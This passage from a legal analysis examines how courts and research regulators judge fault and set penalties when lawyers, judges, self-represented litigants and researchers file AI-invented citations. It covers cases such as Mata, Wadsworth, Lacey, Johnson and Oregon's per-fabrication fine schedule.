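Kramer said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, not to stop anyone from voting. His defence also argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, was not a candidate. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which argument persuaded the jurors or whether they believed him about his motive.

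Kramer clearly knew that the voice was fake and wanted listeners to think it was Biden's. To convict him of voter suppression, the prosecution also had to prove that he knowingly tried to deter people from voting. The regulator found on much the same facts that he intended to cause harm, but it did not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

### Whether courts punish concealment too heavily

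A false citation does much the same initial damage whether or not the signer later lies about it. The opponent still pays someone to look for a case that does not exist, and the client may still lose the benefit of better arguments. It can therefore seem unfair that lawyers' penalties depend so much on how they behave after they are caught. The Quebec litigant knew his cases were fake before he filed them, which nobody has shown about Lee. He paid only $1,000, although he had no licence to lose.

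The table separates the two kinds of conduct. Courts seldom categorize the original filing, so the second column gives the category that the evidence best supports.

| Case | Fault in the original filing | Later conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Negligence; recklessness if Schwartz had already searched for *Varghese* | Stood by the cases; misled the judge about a vacation and about the research | $5,000, shared with their firm |
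| *Crabill* | Negligence | Kept silent, then blamed an intern | Suspension, 90 days served |
| *Fletcher* | Negligence or recklessness | Gave evasive answers about AI | $2,500 |
| *Flycatcher* | Negligence or recklessness | Filed more false citations after warnings | Client lost by default; lawyer paid the opponent's fees |
| Wilson | Unclear | Withheld an explanation and offered substitute cases | $7,500; indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct |
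| Lee | Negligence, possibly recklessness | Lied to the court and her regulator | Six-month suspension; contempt case pending |

Fines do not always follow this pattern. The lawyer in *Noland* acted in good faith but had to pay four times the penalty in *Fletcher* for a similar number of errors. Concealment seems to matter more when a lawyer's licence is at stake, and the tribunal in Lee's case said so.

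One reason to punish a lie is that it does further damage. Somebody had to establish that Wilson's 1,395 pages did not contain the four cases. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), which ACTL includes, the court had to issue four directions before a lawyer admitted using AI, although it made the lawyer pay only $100.

Deterrence is a stronger reason. Suppose an honest admission costs a lawyer $2,000 and a lie costs nothing unless a court exposes it. If courts expose half of these lies, the penalty must exceed $4,000 to make honesty cheaper. If they expose one in five, it must exceed $10,000.

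This argument supports leniency for people who tell the truth, but judges can't always recognise them. Myers rewarded Lee for an apology that contained a lie, and Lee faced criminal prosecution after she corrected the lie. Judges would do better to base leniency on things they can verify, such as prompt withdrawal of the filing or a complete chat log, than on how sorry the lawyer sounds. They should also give more credit for a correction made after six days, like Crabill's, than for one made after five months.

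Compensating the opponent should be separate from punishing the lawyer. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a judge in British Columbia accepted that a lawyer had been naive about ChatGPT and refused to order special costs, which are punitive. He still made her pay personally for the extra work caused by the two invented cases she had cited. If courts did this routinely, opponents would recover those expenses whether the lawyer had lied or admitted the mistake, and the heavier penalties for concealment would be much easier to defend.

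## Dividing fault among several people

Several people often handle a filing before a judge reads it, and they rarely know the same things. The person who used the AI tool may not be the one who signs the document, and the signer may not know that anyone used AI. Each person needs a separate finding on fault, based on what they had a duty to check and what they knew at the time.

### The signer's duty

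In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a family sued over a fire that they blamed on a hoverboard. Their lawyers' motions to exclude some evidence from the trial cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Rudwin Ayala had drafted the motions and asked an AI tool run by his firm, Morgan & Morgan, to add case law. His supervisor, Michael Morgan, apparently never saw a copy before the filing. Neither did Taly Goody, the local counsel (the locally licensed lawyer who sponsors colleagues from elsewhere). The motions carried all three lawyers' electronic signatures.

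In his *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), Judge Kelly Rankin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming found that all three lawyers had breached Rule 11. He relied on *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court called the signer's responsibility "nondelegable". A partner who signs a filing can let an associate do the research, but the partner is still responsible if the associate fails to do it.

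This is not quite strict liability, since Rankin wrote that it might have been a closer call if Morgan or Goody had made some inquiry, although they would probably then have found the problem. The citations lacked page references and full dates, which a careful reader might have noticed without knowing anything about AI. On this reasoning, a signer may have a defence if they read the motion and checked part of it, but not if they never opened it.

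By signing the motions, three lawyers told the court that they stood behind them, but only one had read them. It is reasonable to expect each signer to check the same nine citations, even if that may seem wasteful. A supervisor with nothing to add can leave their name off, but local counsel often can't, because courts require them to take responsibility for visiting lawyers.

Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. He credited their honesty and was generous about their delay. The defendants had raised the possible use of AI on 29 January, but the lawyers did not discover the mistake until he ordered them to explain themselves on 6 February.

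### The supervisor's duty

Supervisors have a separate duty to oversee other people's work, and they can breach it without signing anything. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a federal judge in California wrote that a supervising lawyer should at least read every pleading and check its citations. This standard is stricter than the professional rule the judge cited, which requires reasonable efforts. It would leave little difference between supervising a filing and signing it.

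Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), both signed the brief and supervised the staff member who helped prepare it. He told the staff member to upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and then worked on the draft himself for six hours. The brief still had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results" when it reached the judges. It cited real authorities but contained three invented quotations and wrongly stated that the court had reversed a sentence increase it had upheld.

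The judges said Howe should not have relied on staff to supervise the AI's work. They made no finding against the employee, who had apparently done what he asked. An employee who follows a lawyer's instructions and hides nothing bears little fault. The court in *Lnu v. Blanche* likewise punished the lawyers and not the unlicensed graduate who had drafted the brief.

### When one person has the knowledge and another has the duty

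Two law firms represented the same client in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them he had used AI. They did not ask how he had made it, and they put the material into the brief. Nobody at either firm seems to have checked it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

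Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over documents, emailed the lawyers about two authorities he couldn't verify. K&L Gates sent him a new version the same day, without those two, and said it had updated the citations. The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

In his sanctions order (2025), Wilner found that the lawyers had "collectively acted in a manner that was tantamount to bad faith". *Fink v. Gomez* requires a further factor besides recklessness, and he pointed to the improper purpose of influencing his analysis, although every brief is meant to do that.

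The collective finding also hides differences between the lawyers. Copeland knew the research came from AI, but he may have expected his colleagues to check an outline. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know about the AI, so their first submission was merely negligent. Their second was worse because by then they knew that two citations from the same source were bad, and they still did not check the rest. If a court combines one lawyer's knowledge with another's failure to check, it can find recklessness even though neither lawyer was reckless alone.

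Judge Sharion Aycock distinguished more carefully among the lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees in which both sides cited invented cases. On each side, a lawyer from another state had drafted the filings with AI, and the filings carried the signature of local counsel, who had not checked them. In the *Sanctions Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2026), Aycock found that the drafters had acted in bad faith and that local counsel had been negligent.

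Kathleen Wilson, who drafted for the plaintiff, said she had not known what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her, but found only that she "knew, or reasonably should have known" of the risks. "Knew" describes recklessness and "should have known" describes negligence, so the finding is a weak basis for bad faith. Two months after the hearing, Wilson filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy case. She was plainly reckless by then, but Aycock did not count that filing towards the penalty because it was made in another court.

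The evidence was stronger against Kathryn Williams, who drafted for the city. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output, and most of the training courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. Aycock also found that she knew her research software was not designed for Mississippi law.

The local lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, did not know AI had been used. Ridgeway had discussed the drafts with Wilson but had not checked the citations. McClinton had let Williams sign earlier filings for him that he had not read, and she did so again in this case. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp".

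The last column of the table gives the category that best fits the evidence, which is not always the court's own.

| Person and role | What they knew | Finding | Penalty | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth*: Ayala, drafter | AI had supplied the cases | Breach of Rule 11 | $3,000; removal from the case | Negligence; recklessness if he had received his firm's AI training |
| *Wadsworth*: Morgan, supervisor and signer | Nothing about the AI | Breach of Rule 11 | $1,000 | Negligence |
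| *Wadsworth*: Goody, local counsel and signer | Nothing about the AI | Breach of Rule 11 | $1,000 | Negligence |
| *Lacey*: Copeland, author of the outline | AI had produced the research | Collective conduct tantamount to bad faith | None personally; the firms paid $31,100 | Negligence, possibly recklessness |
| *Lacey*: K&L Gates lawyers, who filed the brief | Nothing about the AI; later, that two citations were bad | As for Copeland | As for Copeland | Negligence, then recklessness |
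| *Farris*: Howe, signer and supervisor | AI had written the first draft | Failure to verify and supervise | No fee; removal; referral | Negligence |
| *Farris*: staff member | AI was producing a draft | None | None | No fault shown |
| *Withers*: Wilson, drafter | AI had written the draft; she denied knowing the risk | Bad faith | $2,500; two-year ban from that court; AI course; referral | Recklessness, if the judge was right to disbelieve her |
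| *Withers*: Williams, drafter | AI had done the research; she knew the risk | Bad faith | $3,500; two-year ban from that court; referral | Recklessness |
| *Withers*: Ridgeway and McClinton, local counsel | Nothing about the AI | Negligence | $1,000 each; disqualification; referral | Negligence |

### When the firm pays

Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' breaches unless there are "exceptional circumstances", a term the rule does not define. Rankin nevertheless did not sanction Morgan & Morgan. The firm had trained its employees not to use the AI tool the way Ayala did, and after the show-cause order it made users acknowledge that they must verify the output. Rankin said he would probably have ordered something similar.

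In *Lacey*, by contrast, Wilner penalised none of the lawyers personally. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, mostly to cover his own fees. Each firm was liable for the whole amount, so he did not need to decide how much of the blame belonged to each. This is a practical way to compensate an opponent, but a disciplinary body can't suspend lawyers without deciding what each one did.

A policy can move blame from the firm to the lawyer who ignored it, as happened to Williams. This is fair only if the firm enforces the policy. Rankin's order mentions training at Morgan & Morgan but not whether the firm checked that lawyers followed it. Ayala was able to file motions in his supervisor's name without showing them to the supervisor. A firm that makes a second person confirm every citation has a much stronger case for avoiding blame.

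In *Quinteros v. Harbor Distributing*, a California employment case, a law firm used a contract lawyer and did not check his work, according to the blog post *Quinteros v. Harbor Dist. Co* (2026). The trial court penalized the firm and three of its lawyers. It ordered payments of $5,000 to the opponent and $1,000 to the court, according to Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC, 2026 WL 1693424 (Cal. Ct. App. 2026)* (2026). In September 2026 the California Supreme Court refused to review the penalty, according to California Courts' *Calif. Supreme Court Lets Stand Attorney Sanctions for AI Hallucinations* (2026).

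### *Torres Campos v. Munoz*

A false citation can also pass from one side to the other and then to the judge. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog that his former partner, Leslie Munoz, had kept. Munoz had read a Reddit article about *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent California Supreme Court case. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, who was representing her for free, cited *Twigg* in a letter, along with a second false citation, *Marriage of Teegarden*. Bonar also filed a declaration in which Munoz relied on *Twigg*.

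Torres lost. The court commissioner told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling, which is common practice. The lawyer's draft cited both cases, and the commissioner signed it. The Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how each person accepted the citations because the previous person had.

In its March 2026 opinion, reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, the appeal court held that the commissioner had been wrong to rely on fictional cases, but it left the order in place because Torres had forfeited the argument. Under the forfeiture rule, a party normally can't raise an error on appeal if they could have objected to it in the trial court but didn't. This stops people from holding back an objection in case they lose. Torres's lawyer had written the order and had a duty to check its citations, and the judges were confident that an objection would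 have fixed the problem.

A month earlier, James Mixon, a managing attorney at another division of the same court, had argued for the opposite rule in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (Mixon, 2026). He proposed that appeal courts should always reverse decisions based on fabricated authority, because they cannot properly review them. In this case, automatic reversal would have given Torres a second chance because of an order that his own lawyer had drafted. Forfeiture, however, made him suffer for a falsehood that the other side had introduced, and Munoz kept the dog. The judges had discretion to overlook the forfeiture, so they could have ordered a new hearing and penalised his lawyer instead, although his side had also failed to supply a record of the original hearing, which would have hampered any appeal.

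Bonar was probably negligent when she first cited *Twigg*. When Torres's lawyer eventually said the case was invented, Bonar called it "legitimate", added more false publication details and accused the lawyer of incompetence. The judges inferred that she had knowingly broken the rules and fined her $5,000. They did not fine Torres's lawyer, who, on this evidence, was negligent. They also warned judges to verify the citations in draft orders from lawyers, even if the judges don't use AI themselves.

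### Judges' own orders

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings containing false material that their staff had produced with AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in education. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Wingate initially attributed the problems to clerical errors.

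Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they had used AI and published their answers in October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against his office's policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Neals put his unwritten policy in writing, and Wingate added a second review and began requiring printed copies of cited cases. The federal courts' administrative office had issued interim guidance on AI that summer.

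The intern broke a rule, and the judges were at least negligent in letting unchecked drafts leave their offices. A lawyer in their position would have breached Rule 11, which covers lawyers and litigants but not judges. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers for blaming typographical errors, but only after finding that they knew the explanation was untrue. There was no such finding about Wingate's explanation.

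### People without lawyers

A person without a lawyer usually uses the AI tool, reviews its output and signs the filing, so nobody else shares the fault. Courts still tend to be more lenient with them than with lawyers. Under Rule 11, federal judges may consider whether the person had legal training and what penalty would deter others, given the person's means. Self-represented litigants also have no law licence to lose, and many use AI because they can't afford a lawyer.

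New York's state judges have followed this pattern. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases of false AI material in a year, six of them involving self-represented litigants, and found no large fines against non-lawyers. One litigant said in his defence that he lacked access to specialised legal resources. This excuses an inaccuracy better than a fabrication, because it can take legal training to see that a real case does not support the point.

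California's appeal courts have become stricter about fake citations from people without lawyers. In 2025 one court declined to penalise a self-represented litigant for citing fictitious cases but warned that later litigants "may not be so fortunate", according to the blog post *No AI sanctions here* (2025). In March 2026 another court, in *Sheerer v. Panas*, applied the rules on fake citations equally to people without lawyers, again without imposing a penalty, according to the blog post *Sanctions*.

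In August 2026 a California court sanctioned a husband and wife who had cited non-existent authorities and invented quotations while representing themselves against the Bank of New York Mellon. It ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal, according to California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions* (2026), and left the trial court to decide the amount. They had admitted the errors and apologised, but the blog post *Appeal Sanctions* reports that contradictory statements damaged their credibility.

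Fee awards compensate the opponent, whose costs are the same whether or not a lawyer wrote the brief. But they could easily be a heavier penalty than a fine. In *Lacey*, Wilner made two law firms pay only $5,000 of the nearly $25,000 their opponent had spent on its brief and the sanctions hearing, while the couple must pay all the reasonable fees for an entire appeal. A court could avoid that imbalance by charging self-represented people only for the extra work their false citations caused.

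Inexperience stops being much of an excuse once a person knows the citations are false, as the Quebec man did, or evades responsibility for them. In *Saxena v. Martinez-Hernandez* (2025), a federal judge in Nevada said that a self-represented man's AI-generated cases, and his refusal to accept responsibility for them, further justified ending his lawsuit.

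## Matching the penalty to the fault

Disciplinary bodies that follow the ABA Standards start from the lawyer's mental state when they choose a penalty. Judges who fine lawyers during a case have no comparable guide, and their fines often depend more on how many false citations a brief contained, or on what the opponent spent, than on what the lawyer knew.

### Oregon's price list

In December 2025, the Oregon Court of Appeals began setting a penalty for each fabrication in a brief. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, a lawyer's brief had cited two invented cases and attributed an invented rule to a real case. Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) ordered the lawyer to pay $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for the invented rule, for a total of $2,000. The $1,000 penalty also applies to false quotations. Lagesen does not explain why the penalty for a false quotation is twice that for an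 invented case, but the difference is sensible because a false quotation from a real case is harder to detect than an invented case.

Nine days later Mark Clarke, a federal judge in Oregon, used the same amounts in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. He fined the lead lawyer $15,500, made up of $7,500 for 15 invented cases and $8,000 for eight invented quotations. He called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", the ABA Journal reports. In March 2026 he added $94,704.38 for the defendants' legal fees, according to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). The lead lawyer owed 85% of this. The local counsel owed the rest for failing to "meaningfully participate", according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026).

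The state court applied its schedule again that month in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*. The court found at least 15 invented cases ($7,500) and nine invented quotations ($9,000), according to the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026). The fines totaled $16,500, but the court capped them at $10,000.

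Courts differed even on which invented quotations to count. In *Doiban*, the state court charged for invented quotations whether they were attributed to real cases or invented ones. In *Couvrette*, Clarke did not charge for three quotations attributed to invented cases. If he had counted as the state court did, the fine would have been $18,500.

The schedule sets the penalty at $500 per invented case, regardless of fault. A lawyer who knowingly cites one owes $500, while a careless lawyer who leaves 15 in a brief owes $7,500. In *Couvrette*, the defendants pointed out two invented cases on 4 April 2025, and the plaintiffs' reply of 2 May cited six more. Filing unchecked citations after that warning was at least reckless, but the penalty for each invented case was still $500. Doubling the penalty for invented cases filed after a warning would be an easy improvement.

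When the penalty depends on the number of errors, lawyers can predict it, and the judge does not have to decide what anyone was thinking. The number of errors is also a rough measure of how much work they cause.

### Where fault comes back in

Lagesen called the *Ringo* amounts reasonable "at least" for what appeared to be a first offence. She also took the lack of a "forthright explanation" as a reason to think that, without a penalty, the conduct might recur. On both points, the lawyer's record and later behaviour mattered more than what the lawyer knew when filing.

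The same is true of the discount in *Doiban*. The court gave it because the lawyer had responded to the show-cause order before the *Ringo* decision came out, explained in detail how the errors happened, and introduced new checking procedures. He said his staff had copied the citations from a web page they found through a search engine. The court found only that he "at least should have known" that filing unchecked citations might breach his duties, which is a finding of negligence.

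The reduction looks generous. The opponent's lawyer had emailed him about the citations in April 2025 and raised them again in a footnote to the answering brief. He did nothing for seven months, until the judges questioned him in person, and he never explained the delay. The first reason is also hard to reconcile with *Couvrette*, where the lawyers had filed all three briefs months before *Ringo*, but Clarke still imposed the full penalty.

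In *Williams v. Honl*, Oregon's appeals court dropped the schedule. Six of the nine cases cited in a brief did not contain the quotation or support the point attributed to them, so the schedule would have produced a fine of at least $6,000. Lagesen (2026) instead ordered the lawyers to pay the opponent's fees of $8,044.25. She criticised their first attempt to replace the brief, which did not mention AI, but thought the conduct unlikely to recur. She also refused to dismiss the appeal, because nothing suggested that the client had encouraged the use of fabricated authority. Clarke did dismiss the claims in *Couvrette*, where the evidence suggested that the client had helped produce the false material.

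People without lawyers have paid much less. Joyce (2026), writing for the same court in *Boersma v. Davenport*, ordered a woman representing herself to pay $500 in total for several fabricated citations. In June the Oregon Supreme Court imposed the same amount in *Aldridge v. Tussing* (2026) and allowed an amended filing. It dismissed another petition after receiving new fake citations within 12 hours of its order, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

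### Heavier penalties in *Whiting* and *Johnson*

In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* for briefs containing more than two dozen false or misleading citations. It also ordered them to pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal and double costs. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that one supposed decision, *Berg v. Knox County*, appeared on Westlaw only in the lawyers' own briefs.

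Under Oregon's schedule, 24 errors would cost between $12,000 and $24,000, depending on their type. The Sixth Circuit went higher, and the lawyers' record helps to explain why. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that the lawyers refused to comply with the show-cause order. One had received a public censure in 2017 for lack of candour. While the other was still writing briefs for these appeals, a federal trial court suspended him for five years for lying to it. The judges said that smaller fines had proved inadequate. They did not find that either lawyer had used AI.

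Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, had already lost faith in fines when she decided *Johnson v. Dunn* in July 2025. Three lawyers were defending a prison lawsuit for the state. One drafted two routine motions about evidence. A partner added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, against his firm's policy, and the drafter signed the motions. The head of their practice group skimmed one of them. Five citations were false or unsupported. In Oregon, that would cost at most $3,500.

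Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not fine them. She also made them give her order to their clients, their colleagues, and the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She wrote that "no lesser sanction will serve the necessary deterrent purpose", according to *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025).

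### The factors that recur

The most useful comparison of penalties is a 12-page chart of earlier cases that Judge Kevins (2026), of a New York trial court, attached to her decision in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* The chart marks each mitigating factor with a plus sign and each aggravating factor with a minus sign. In *Cassata*, an associate defending an architect in a lawsuit over a collapsed house had pasted much of another lawyer's brief into her own. Her brief contained two invented cases, an invented quotation and two real cases that did not support her points. Kevins fined the associate and her supervisor $1,000 each and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 of the opponent's fees.

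Five factors recur in the chart and the Oregon cases:

- **Number.** The fine was $2,000 for three falsehoods in *Ringo* and $15,500 for 23 in *Couvrette*.
- **Notice.** In *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a lawyer corrected nothing after the opponent raised the problem, at a cost to the opponent of more than $7,500. The judge fined the lawyer $2,000.
- **Repetition.** A magistrate judge in Indiana recommended $5,000 for each of three briefs with invented cases, though the trial judge later modified the recommendation.
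- **Harm.** In *United States v. McGee*, the defendant asked for a new lawyer and the court had to postpone a complex criminal trial. It fined the original lawyer $5,000 and publicly reprimanded him.
- **Prompt correction.** A Connecticut lawyer who admitted the error promptly and cancelled the AI subscription paid $500. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, an Oregon case that NWSidebar contrasts with *Couvrette*, a firm's quick admission and voluntary remedies satisfied the judge.

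Findings of bad faith are a poor guide to the size of a fine. According to Kevins's chart, judges found bad faith in *Benjamin v. Costco* and *Ramirez v. Humala* but imposed only $1,000 in each. For *OTG v. Ottogi*, the chart lists no bad faith, and it lists candour and a prompt admission by the lawyer, but the fine was $3,000.

This is probably because *Benjamin* and *Ramirez* were federal cases in New York, where a judge acting unprompted generally cannot punish a lawyer under Rule 11 without finding bad faith. A judge who wants to impose even a small fine therefore has a reason to describe carelessness as something worse. Manasco faced similar pressure in *Johnson* because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the disclosure of evidence. She had to rely on the court's inherent power, which required her to find conduct "tantamount to bad faith".

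The last column of the table gives the category that best fits the evidence, and the second applies Oregon's prices to every case.

| Case | Oregon's price | Actual penalty | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ringo* | $2,000 | $2,000 | At least negligence; no clear explanation |
| *Couvrette* | $15,500 | $15,500, $94,704 in fees, claims dismissed | Recklessness after the April warning |
| *Doiban* | $16,500 | $10,000 | Negligence, then seven months' silence after notice |
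| *Williams* | At least $6,000 | $8,044 in fees | Negligence, possibly recklessness |
| *Whiting* | At least $12,000 | $30,000, fees and double costs | At least negligence; the lawyers would not explain |
| *Johnson* | $2,500 to $3,500 | Reprimand, removal and referral for three lawyers | Recklessness by the partner; negligence by the other two |
| *Cassata* | $4,000 | $2,000 and $8,000 in fees | Negligence |

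### Whether penalties deter

Clarke added fees in *Couvrette* partly because he doubted that a price list would deter anyone. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, in a passage that Vaquill AI quotes. A rough calculation supports him. A brief with 20 unchecked citations from a tool that invents 2% of them would contain 0.4 invented cases on average, which would bring $200 in fines under the schedule. If courts catch half of them, the expected fine is $100. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour bills that much in 20 minutes, about the time it takes to look up the citations. Reading the cases would take far longer, so the fine alone gives her little financial reason to read them.

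Fee awards can far exceed the fine, and in *Couvrette* they were six times as large. They also reward opponents for finding errors, which makes detection more likely. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their false citations. Publicity and the loss of clients may deter lawyers even more, though nobody has measured this.

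The number of cases has kept rising despite the penalties. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in Charlotin's database from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. The increase alone doesn't show that sanctions are ineffective.

These figures cannot support that conclusion, because the database records decisions, not filings. The number of decisions depends on how many briefs contain AI-written material, how often lawyers leave errors in it, and how many of those errors somebody catches and a judge writes about. Only the second factor measures carelessness. Suppose AI use in briefs grew tenfold between 2024 and 2025 and the share of errors caught doubled. If lawyers had been just as careless as before, decisions would have increased 20-fold. They increased about 15-fold, so on these assumptions the rate of uncorrected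 errors fell by about a quarter.

The delay between filing and sanction is another problem. The lawyer in *Doiban* filed his brief in November 2024, and the court fined him 16 months later. Some of the 2026 decisions therefore punish people who filed before courts began imposing heavier penalties. Sanctions may even increase the number of recorded cases, if fee awards encourage opponents to check more citations. For the same reasons, the recent fall in Charlotin's worldwide figures does not prove that sanctions work.

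A better test would be to check the citations in random samples of appeal briefs from before and after *Ringo*, both in Oregon and in a neighbouring state without a schedule. If errors fell faster in Oregon, the schedule would probably be part of the reason.

### The argument for leniency

Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, argue that the sanctions in *Johnson* were far too severe for an honest mistake. Two of the three lawyers did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. All three admitted the errors, and their firm then checked 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones. The motions did not misstate the underlying law, and the opponent lost only the time it took to point out the errors. Artigliere and Hamilton also note that reported cases make up a tiny share of the millions of documents filed each year.

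One proposal would have judges score each case as high, medium or low on four points: harm, each lawyer's culpability, correction and candour, and the need for deterrence. Low and medium scores would lead to training, a written admonition or payment of the opponent's fees. Judges would remove lawyers from a case or refer them for discipline only when the scores were high. Xavier Rodriguez, a sitting federal judge in Texas, has also said that many of his colleagues have overreacted.

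Courts have answered the claim that fake citations did little harm. Lagesen wrote in *Ringo* that judges must spend time on every false authority, if only to assure the public that they are not relying on invented law. Manasco refused to consider whether real cases supported the same points as the fake ones. Another New York judge, whom Kevins quotes, gave a good reason for that refusal: when a fake case supports an uncontroversial statement, nobody has reason to doubt that the case exists.

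These answers justify some penalty in every case, but not the same penalty for three people who knew different things. Artigliere and Hamilton are right about the two lawyers who trusted a partner's edits. Those lawyers were negligent, and "tantamount to bad faith" describes their conduct poorly. The argument is weaker for the partner, who broke a rule written to prevent exactly this error. Artigliere and Hamilton also warn that harsh penalties will discourage lawyers from using valuable tools, but they offer no evidence that this has happened.

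Removing lawyers also affects their client, who has to find new ones. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Michael Wilner accepted a similar harm to the client when he denied her the documents she had requested, reasoning that lawyers would "undoubtedly" be deterred if their clients lost because of fake law. He had no more evidence for this than Manasco had for her view that nothing milder would work. Until someone produces such evidence, judges should prefer penalties that fall on the lawyer. In *Johnson*, that could have meant a reprimand and a referral for the partner, and an order that all three pay for the opponent's wasted time.

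## Experts, researchers, consultants and police

A lawyer who carelessly cites an invented case in a US court has usually broken a rule, but a scientist who carelessly cites an invented article may not have, because the main federal rule on research misconduct does not cover negligence. For expert witnesses, consultants and police chiefs, the outcome can depend more on who has the power to act against them than on what they knew.

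### The US research misconduct rule

Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers biomedical and behavioural research supported by the US Public Health Service, including research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Under the current text in eCFR's *Title 42*, a finding of misconduct requires that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

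The revised rule, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), governs allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026, even about older papers. It defines the three states of mind for the first time:

- *Intentionally* means "with the aim of carrying out the act".
- *Knowingly* means "with awareness of the act".
- *Recklessly* means "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

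The first two definitions are loosely worded, since anyone who pastes in a reference list is aware of pasting it. The "act" must therefore be the fabrication itself, and a researcher cannot be aware of the fabrication without knowing that the reference is false.

The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026) explains how universities should apply the definitions. The test of recklessness is subjective, so a university must show that the researcher knew of a risk in the particular circumstances and was indifferent to it. Showing poor practice, or that the researcher should have taken more care, is not enough. A university that finds a researcher reckless cannot also find that they acted knowingly.

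The university or the government must prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the "clear and convincing" one used in most US lawyer discipline. It is less clear who must prove honest error, which the rule excludes from misconduct. The same office's *Honest Error* (2025) says that universities need not disprove honest error unless there is some evidence of it. But the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarises the office's August 2026 guidance on AI, warns that researchers must prove honest error themselves if an AI tool has altered their data.

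The office suggests testing a claim of honest error by searching the researcher's other papers for a pattern and checking whether most of the mistakes favoured the hypothesis. Arizona advises researchers to keep all their chat logs. Knowingly destroying research records after learning of an allegation is itself evidence of misconduct.

### Whether an invented reference is misconduct

Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that a researcher who doesn't check AI output is reckless because these tools are well known to invent sources. But federal guidance published ten weeks later requires proof that the particular researcher knew of the risk, although few researchers can plausibly claim ignorance by now.

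Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that findings based on recklessness alone are rare. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* cites *ORI v. Kreipke* (2018) as a precedent for the principle that an author can be liable for recklessly permitting false material in a paper.

Even a deliberately invented reference may fall outside the rule, because fabrication means making up *data or results*. In a May post written with the integrity office, NIH (2026) warned that presenting non-existent references as real could be data fabrication. The office's August guidance was narrower. According to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, a hallucinated citation may not be fabrication unless the references themselves are data, as they can be in a literature review.

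Resnik and Hosseini had proposed much the same distinction in March. They imagine a systematic review reporting that five of 100 articles mention a particular side effect of a drug. If an AI tool invented those five articles, the finding is invented too. In most other papers, references give credit or background, and the findings don't depend on them.

They support this with a US government definition of data as material "necessary to validate research findings", which fits the example well. They also rely on a European definition, but it covers documents "other than scientific publications", so it is a poor basis for treating published articles as data.

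The table applies the rule to an invented article in two kinds of paper.

| What the researcher knew | Background reference in a laboratory study | Article counted in a systematic review |
|---|---|---|
| The article does not exist | Probably not fabrication | Knowing fabrication |
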